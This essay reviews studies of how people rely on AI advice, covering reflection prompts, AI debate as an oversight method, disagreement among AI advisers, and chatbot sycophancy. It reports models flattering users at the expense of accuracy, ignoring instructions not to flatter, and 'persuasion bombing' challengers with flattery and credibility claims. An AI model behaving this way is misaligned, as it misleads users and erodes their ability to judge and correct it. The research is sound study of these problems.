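A reflection machine questions a decision without proposing one. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) defend such machines on moral grounds. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, people know of the evidence but follow the system anyway, treating it as a higher authority. They argue that this deference interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgment when the stakes are high.

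A second recommendation is a poor remedy for deference because people can defer to it too, whereas a question gives them no answer to copy. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which a faulty automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. A reflection machine could ask pilots which instruments showed that this engine was burning. That would give pilots who hadn't looked at the instruments a reason to do so. Those who had looked would need a harder question, such as why they trusted the checklist more than the instruments.

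Jovchevski and colleagues want such friction to produce "critical trust" and not just suspicion. They also propose using "defeaters", which in philosophy are pieces of information that remove or outweigh the grounds for a belief.

This argument values exercising judgment apart from accuracy, so a doctor who copies a correct diagnosis without thinking has still failed. But the patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be correct, and AACT shows that a system can make people think harder without improving their answers. The moral case is therefore strongest where a person must be able to justify the decision to others, as in court, or where the system is often wrong.

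Questions can also steer people. AACT asks only about features that are important to its model's output, so people may infer that output. A question can also waste time if it doesn't help, as happened in *Confirmation bias*, a study by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025). They asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written, which might help them check its answer.

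The questions didn't improve accuracy. People who received them got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers also got 73% right, though so small a group gives only a rough comparison.

After their research, people in both main groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people already expected the AI to be right. That is plausible, since a wrong answer can contain many true statements that are easy to verify. But online sources may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know how confident people became in the same wrong answers without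 knowing which answer the AI had chosen.

### Questions before a group discussion

Questions may help more when people are trying to understand a disagreement than when they are trying to find a correct answer. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video.

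The researchers scored the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, on which groups score higher when people justify their claims, respect counterarguments and look for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had answered in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot detectably improved scores only in groups whose members had disagreed at the start.

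Written reflection didn't detectably improve the discussions, but it made people rate their understanding of the policy lower than the video group did. Their opinions were also slightly more extreme, so thinking alone may have hardened their views.

These policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the study could not measure accuracy. For its main measure, a language model, Gemma 4, scored what people wrote, so the study did not rely mainly on self-report. The chatbot also ran on Gemma 4, so people who had just talked to it might have picked up ways of arguing that the model scores highly, even if their discussions were otherwise no better. The researchers compared Gemma 4's scores with another Google model's and checked 108 messages by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

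The effects on self-reports were smaller. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot rated their understanding of the other side's reasons about 0.17 standard deviations higher than people in either of the other groups did. After the discussion, this difference was no longer detectable. The chatbot also made people reconsider earlier. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of people who reflected in writing and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, average opinion change was about the same in all three groups. The chatbot therefore seems to have given people some of the benefit of a discussion in advance.

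### Is assigned dissent hollow?

The main objection to devil's advocates is that they would object to anything, so people who know this will soon stop listening to them.

Han and Martelaro's study offers some evidence against this. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 read step-by-step instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI. They instructed the AI to be adversarial, and the students knew that its objections were synthetic. It might object, for example, that older residents without smartphones could not use a feature. Each student in the AI group saw four objections, marked the useful ones, and then saw four more.

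| Average per student | Own review | Written steps | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Self-rated reconsideration (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Self-rated change in design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The students labelled about half of the AI's objections useful and a quarter not useful, and some changed their designs in response. One had planned for a chatbot to resolve every question online, but after an objection about older residents, the student had the chatbot pass people on to the city's call centre. However, 11 of the 15 students also used a feature to mark ideas they didn't want the AI to criticise further. If people can exempt the ideas they are most attached to, a critic may miss the ones that most need criticism.

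Students who followed the written steps reported as much reconsideration as those who faced the AI's objections, and the number of edits did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Much of the effect may therefore have come from thinking about other people's interests, whether or not an AI objected. It's also unclear whether the designs improved, because no independent judge rated them. The students' own ratings of how well they had met the goal did not differ detectably between groups.

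*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests debate on questions with known answers. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. AI safety researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it.

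In the study, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded research into it. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the people began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

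In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, consultancy, one copy argued for one statement, true or false, and the person could question it. Both are forms of assigned advocacy, because the AI was given its position regardless of what it would have answered itself. Some people then discussed the debate in small groups or with two more AIs, each assigned to one side.

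| Procedure | Right at first | Right after AI arguments | Right after discussion | Average confidence, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | 53 → 57 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 56 → 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 63 → 76 |

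A single assigned advocate often changed people's minds. After consultancy, people gave up 18 of their 41 right answers (44%) and 16 of their 39 wrong ones (41%). They told good arguments from bad no better than if they had switched at random, yet their confidence rose by 16 points. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that a persuasive adviser's false arguments won over about half of the students who received no feedback. A lone devil's advocate can mislead people because they may take its fluency as evidence.

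People judged much better with two advocates, giving up only 4 of their 38 right answers (11%) but 19 of their 54 wrong ones (35%). Accuracy in the debate group started below 50%, so it would have risen even if the arguments had only confused people into guessing, but they would then have lost far more of their right answers. The two switching rates give a d′ of about 0.9, compared with roughly zero for consultancy.

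The benefit was still modest. On a question with two options, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the gap in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. Combining judgments gave the highest accuracy. When Carro and colleagues put people who had seen the same debate into artificial groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. It reached 65.3% when they gave more weight to confident votes.

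Discussion among people after a debate raised their confidence but did not detectably improve their accuracy. During the discussions, seven right answers became wrong and six wrong answers became right, while average self-reported confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler version of two-sided argument in another experiment. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each. Everyone could question the AI before giving a final answer, but half first read its arguments for both options. Those who read the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's own first answer was right on three of the four questions (75%).

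The arguments helped on questions where the AI's first answer was wrong and did no clear harm where it was right. A good critic should achieve this combination, which AACT did not. But the finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and each person faced only one question that the AI first got wrong. People who read both sides also gave less accurate probabilities overall, partly because they were less willing to trust an AI that was usually right.

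People also caught the AI's mistakes without hearing both sides. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the AI's first answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI simply gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions may work less well with newer models whose arguments for a wrong answer are more consistent.

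People in these experiments did not dismiss assigned dissent from the start, but the experiments were too short to show whether people stop listening later. Each judge in the study by Carro and colleagues saw a single debate, and the design students had two rounds of objections in a session of about 90 minutes. The study by Wolczynski and colleagues hints that they might, because self-rated experts were less likely to accept good advice if the AI had always offered advice than if it had sometimes withheld it.

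It would be reasonable for a devil's advocate to lose some influence as users gain experience. It objects whether or not they are wrong, so they should learn to ignore the fact that it has objected. It remains useful only if they keep reading its arguments.

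## What do people do when AI advisers disagree with each other?

AI advisers that answer the same question separately are more likely to disagree on hard cases, so their disagreement, unlike a devil's advocate's objection, could be a warning. Showing people these disagreements might help them decide when to look more closely. This would work only if disagreement predicts error and people know that it does.

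### What a split vote is worth

Suppose two AIs each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64 cases, both are wrong in 4, and they disagree in 32. When they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. As with a person and an AI, agreement is weaker evidence when the two tend to make the same errors. If each AI still gets 80 cases right but both are wrong in 12, they are right in only 86% of the cases where they agree.

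With more advisers, the important number is the margin, which is the majority's votes minus the minority's. If each adviser is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent:

Odds that the majority is right = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) raised to the power of the margin

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6, so it makes sense to trust a narrow majority less. But large panels often split even when the majority is almost certainly right. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in about 61% of cases. Someone who treated every such split as a warning would doubt most of the panel's correct answers.

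Real models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

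Disagreement between AI models can predict error. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances, and accuracy fell as disagreement among the models rose. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured the probability that a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On a widely used multiple-choice test, low probability flagged errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models. Developers would still have to check how well disagreement predicts error in their own system.

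### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people use panels of AI advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. In their main experiment, 260 online workers each judged 50 profiles and then saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, with short explanations. Some workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 profiles.

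People's first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, their final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, their median final accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. Panel size made no detectable difference in the reoffending task, and people did not do detectably better with five AIs than with one in any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. But the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

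The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their own:

| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Under the formula above, a 2–1 or 3–2 majority is as likely to be right as a single AI (70%), and a 4–1 majority is as likely to be right as a unanimous panel of three (93%). People seemed to give less weight to votes that included dissent, although comparisons between panel sizes are rough because each group had only about 30 people. Their caution may have been justified, because AIs probably disagree more on hard cases, so a 3–2 majority may be right less than 70% of the time. After 3–2 votes, people's final answers were not detectably more accurate than their first ones, and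 in the income task their confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6.

With panels of three, RAIR was higher when the AIs were unanimous, and RSR was higher when they were split. This could look as if people knew when to rely on the AIs and when to rely on themselves. But over-reliance in the narrow sense, 1 − RSR, rose along with RAIR:

| Task and vote | Switched when the majority was right (RAIR) | Switched when the majority was wrong (1 − RSR) |
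|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income, split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, split | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, split | 37% | 35% |

People followed unanimous panels more often than split ones, whether the panels were right or wrong. Within each row, they switched at similar rates for correct and incorrect advice, so they showed little ability to tell the two apart. Following unanimous panels more often can still raise accuracy if those panels are right more often than split ones, but it doesn't help people recognise when a unanimous panel is wrong.

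Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of this pattern to pressure to conform, but their evidence is weak. People's average ratings of the pressure they felt were between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and these ratings correlated detectably with switching in only one of nine groups. In a second experiment, giving three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not detectably change how much people relied on them. Some participants may simply have counted votes, as a few said they did.

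### When agreement carries no information

The effect of consensus is hard to measure if advisers also tend to agree on easier cases. Mishra and colleagues removed this problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the recommendation based on both, and half also saw the other two assessments.

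The researchers chose the listings so that the combined recommendation was right 75% of the time, both when the separate assessments agreed and when they conflicted. So if people followed the AI more after seeing agreement, the reason could not be that the advice was better in those cases.

| Separate assessments | Response | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
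| Agreed | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflicted | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This made the AI's errors harder to catch, much as false confirmation by a single AI does. Accuracy on those listings still rose by 3.8 percentage points, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, showing agreement would lower their accuracy. Seeing conflict made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected it to help most.

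These results show that agreement persuades people, but not that following it was unreasonable. Agreement often predicts accuracy, and participants got no feedback showing that it didn't here. They had some reason for caution, though, because the same AI system had produced both assessments and could have made the same mistake twice.

The design also can't show whether people would pay attention to conflict between assessments if it predicted errors. In this experiment it didn't, so they were right to ignore it. If a system were much less accurate when its assessments conflicted, people might learn to treat conflict as a warning, especially if they found out afterwards who had been right.

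The quiz tournament studied by Gor and colleagues suggests that people can learn from an adviser's record. When the two AI teammates disagreed, teams went from choosing the right one 27.1% of the time to 75.0% over the tournament. However, these were expert players who could observe their AI teammates over many questions. The study had no comparison group without that experience, so other differences between rounds may have contributed to the improvement.

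### Second opinions from peers

An earlier set of experiments found almost the opposite, that dissent influenced people and agreement did not. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a recommendation for each review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw a second opinion, which the researchers had collected from other online workers.

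In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced over-reliance in the broad sense but increased under-reliance. Even when the opinions came from peers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. At those rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, and overall accuracy did not detectably change. In a second experiment, telling people that the second opinions came from another AI rather than from peers made no detectable difference.

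When a peer disagreed with the AI, people relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. But a peer's disagreement was weak evidence that the AI was wrong. The peers who usually agreed with the AI did so on 82% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong, so the AI was still right in 57% of their disagreements. Another group of peers disagreed with the AI most of the time, and it was right in about 74% of those disagreements, close to its overall accuracy. Yet these peers reduced people's reliance on the AI even more.

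Results were more promising when people could choose whether to see a second opinion. Among 31 people who asked for at least one opinion from peers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among matched participants who could not ask. Under-reliance did not detectably increase. But the group was small, and its members had chosen to ask, so they may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed.

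The type of conflict may explain why dissent had an effect in this study but not in the one on car prices. Here, a peer's opinion directly challenged the AI's recommendation. In the car study, the AI had considered both the photographs and the specifications before making its recommendation, so people may have assumed it had already resolved the conflict between them.

### What a display of disagreement should include

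People would benefit most from knowing how often the recommendation is right when the advisers agree and how often it is right when they disagree. In the used-car experiment, both figures would have been 75%, so people would have known that agreement didn't make the recommendation more likely to be right. As with displayed confidence scores, the figures would have to be accurate for the cases at hand. A general warning could do harm, because a recommendation that is less reliable than usual may still be better than the person's own judgment.

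People also need to know whether the advisers are independent. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual statements and questions of value with three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. In some of the factual discussions, one chatbot disagreed with the person from the start, and the other two later joined it one by one. These participants ended up more confident than those who faced a single dissenter throughout. They may have taken the growing agreement as new evidence, although they also saw more arguments against their view. Lee and Lee recommend showing whether chatbots share sources or memory, and why a chatbot changed its position.

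It also helps if people can see what the disagreement is about. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people accepted fewer wrong answers when a model's explanation contained inconsistencies. An inconsistency can give people a particular claim to check, which two opposing verdicts on a car's price do not. It might be more useful to tell a buyer that the specifications suggest a fair price but the photographs show damage, so that the buyer can inspect the damage.

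Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement can't persuade people. But anyone who knew this rule could infer agreement from the lack of a warning, as people could in the face-matching experiment with conditional advice.

Finally, Sasahara and colleagues recommend telling people how much disagreement is normal and showing the margin of the vote, so that a few dissenting answers don't make a reliable majority look doubtful. They make an exception for serious risks: if one adviser out of five flags a possible tumour, the doctor should still see that warning.

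## How should a conversational AI disagree with its user?

People often state their views when they ask a chatbot a question, and this can change its answer, whereas an AI that matches faces or reads scans gives the same answer whatever its user thinks. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, removes the disagreement that might have made the person think again.

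Suppose Ruth, the imaginary judge who is right in 70 of 100 cases, tells a chatbot each of her answers. If the chatbot answered independently and was right 80% of the time, it would disagree with her in 38 cases, and 56 of the 62 answers they agreed on (90%) would be right. Suppose instead that it switches to her answer in half of the disagreements, whoever is right. It then agrees with her in 81 cases, and only 63 of those answers (78%) are right. Ruth loses 12 chances to correct an error, and the chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence that she is right than it seems.

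When a persuasive chatbot disagrees with people, it may change their minds without leading them to check anything. For example, the adviser that Jones and colleagues tested talked students out of correct answers.

### How agreement affects certainty

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

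The researchers then tested how such support affects people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read an AI reply that either supported them or sided with the forum's verdict. On a seven-point scale, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the differences were smaller, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people and has the same conclusions.

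Both 2025 experiments compared a supportive AI with an unsupportive one, so they can't show how far either AI moved people from what they would have thought alone. In the live chats, the AI had only one side of each conflict, and some of the people it supported may have been in the right.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain and their attitudes more extreme, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. The increase in certainty came from a one-sided choice of facts, whereas people's enjoyment came from feeling validated. A chatbot that gave people the facts on both sides might therefore be able to stay friendly without making them overconfident. However, in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people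 were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers if it had a warm manner.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how a one-sided choice of facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three were even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, which also fits narrower rules such as "even numbers that rise by two". After each guess, an AI gave another example that obeyed the true rule.

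Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20. Only 8 sequences fit "even numbers that rise by two", while 1,000 fit "any three even numbers". If the AI picks its examples at random from those the true rule allows, seeing 8-10-12 should multiply the odds of the narrower rule by 1,000 ÷ 8 = 125. But if the AI picks 8-10-12 because it fits the person's guess, the example is equally likely under either rule, and the odds should not change. Someone who doesn't know how the AI chooses its examples can become almost certain of a wrong rule after seeing two or three.

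The table shows the results for four ways of choosing examples. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

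Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as an AI told to confirm every guess. People who saw random examples lost most of their confidence, and about seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule at the end, which justified much of their doubt. An AI that always opposes its user still chooses evidence based on the user's view. Examples chosen to contradict people seem to have helped less than random ones, perhaps because a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out one wrong guess but fits several others.

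### A result that most experts did not expect

In the number game, the AI gave people only examples. Ordinary advice contains much more, and Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that the extra content can outweigh the sycophancy. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat before making their decision.

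The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's first leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot brought choices together less, but it did not detectably push people further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

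Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to useful information. Even a flattering reply can contain a fact or an objection that the user had not considered. They found no sign that people changed their choices because they spent longer thinking, so the advice seems to have worked by giving them new information.

This result conflicts less with the work of Cheng and colleagues than it seems, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with an AI that didn't take the user's side. The comparison also mattered in one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The study divided 1,364 people into four groups, three of which discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, while the fourth had no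 AI. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than those with the neutral one. Some of the certainty that the sycophantic chatbot seems to add may therefore be doubt that the challenging chatbot created.

### Do people want an AI that disagrees?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions. When repeatedly challenged with wrong answers, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%. On ordinary questions without this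 pressure, all four did about equally well.

Two hundred people then discussed three policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average score for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted it less than the baseline.

Disagreement had no detectable effect on how often people's opinions shifted, which happened in about 37% of discussions. People lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.6% with the baseline, so doubt did not simply increase with disagreement. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added the most words, but their final emails were not detectably better.

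People may have disliked the objective version more for its tone than for its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) found that direct criticism from a chatbot offended people, while purely polite criticism was less engaging. People may also object to one-sidedness more than to an opposing view. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views had an average trust score of 4.56, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced them and 5.49 for one that gave a balanced account.

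In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. But people don't seem to want more and more flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate either sycophantic version detectably higher than the baseline.

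### Choosing an adviser who shares one's reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) seems to show that people welcome a particular kind of disagreement. The researchers had 121 people read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. A questionnaire had measured which values mattered most to each person, such as caring for others or personal achievement, and the researchers used it to infer which option that person would favour. Three AI advisers then gave advice.

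For someone who put caring for others first, the advice about the party would be as follows:

| Adviser | Advice | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the person's reasons but not the decision | Stay at home, because you can't care for a friend if you overextend yourself | 40% |
| Shares both | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares the decision but not the reasons | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

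Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it appeals to things they care about. But the researchers never asked participants what they would do in each dilemma, and a simpler explanation fits the figures equally well. Suppose people just picked an adviser who recommended the option they wanted, and the questionnaire predicted that option correctly 60% of the time. The adviser recommending the other option would then get 40% of the choices, and if people didn't care about the reasons, the other two advisers would get about 30% each. The actual split was almost exactly this.

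Participants' preference for the first adviser also weakened when they chose advisers for new tasks. They declined all three advisers more often when the AI would have a larger role: 12% of cases when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them. The study did not measure whether an adviser's disagreement led anyone to reconsider.

### When a model defends its own answer

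A model can also defend its answer too hard, as Randazzo and colleagues describe in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a Harvard Business School working paper. Staff at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment (Walsh, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*). The study included 244 consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). The researchers examined 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's work.

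"Persuasion bombing" means responding to a challenge with more and more persuasion instead of reconsidering the answer. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other support for it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its own credibility and attempts to build rapport. A model can therefore flatter its user without agreeing with them.

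A record of the model's tactics can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Some of the behaviour is also unsurprising, because a person who asks for a justification should expect more supporting evidence. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the business task had a correct answer, and without one it is hard to tell stubbornness from a reasonable defence. He also points out that the model dates from 2023. The much newer model that Naveed and Fain tested had nearly the opposite weakness, since without special instructions it often ended up with a wrong answer after users pushed back.

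Training a model just to stand firm would not solve the problem, because users are sometimes right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested this with small language models. When the models had to reply briefly, making them less likely to give in also made them less likely to correct real mistakes. When they had room to reason, the two tendencies were no longer linked, and in most settings a challenge led to more corrections than new errors. The results might differ with larger models or with users who give arguments.

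### OpenAI's rules and what models do

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), tells the assistant not to agree to everything "like a sycophant". The assistant "may politely push back" if a request conflicts with established principles or the user's interests. This provision permits an objection but doesn't require one, and it covers requests, not mistaken beliefs. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

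These aims can conflict, because a model that volunteers an objection may seem to steer its user, while one that holds back may leave them to decide without knowing about a mistake. Models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update and attributed the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on approval could reward agreement, given how people rated the objective chatbot in Naveed and Fain's study. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the document.

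An instruction to disagree can fail without anyone noticing. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,930 turns of conversation between young adults and a GPT-4o chatbot that helped them reflect on their careers. The chatbot followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns despite instructions not to flatter, and it almost never challenged them despite instructions to do so gently.

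### Object, stay silent or ask?

The case for an AI volunteering objections is that users can't ask for a correction they don't know they need. Studies of chatbots that challenge their users have mostly measured the users' certainty and approval rather than their accuracy. The number game did measure accuracy, and 14.1% of people found the rule when the AI contradicted their guesses, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 chose the examples freely. The evidence for that difference is weak because its margin of error just includes zero.

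A chatbot that objects whenever it leans the other way will also be wrong quite often. Return to Ruth and a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Suppose it is highly confident in half of the 100 cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 65% of the rest. If its errors are independent of hers, its disagreements with her divide as follows:

| Chatbot's confidence | Chatbot right, Ruth wrong | Chatbot wrong, Ruth right | Share of objections that are right |
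|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 2 | 89% |
| Low | 10 | 12 | 44% |

If the chatbot objected only when highly confident, it would make 16 objections instead of 38, and nearly all would be right. But about 10 of Ruth's errors would pass without comment and, as with conditional advice, she might take the silence for agreement. The policy also depends on the chatbot's metacognitive sensitivity.

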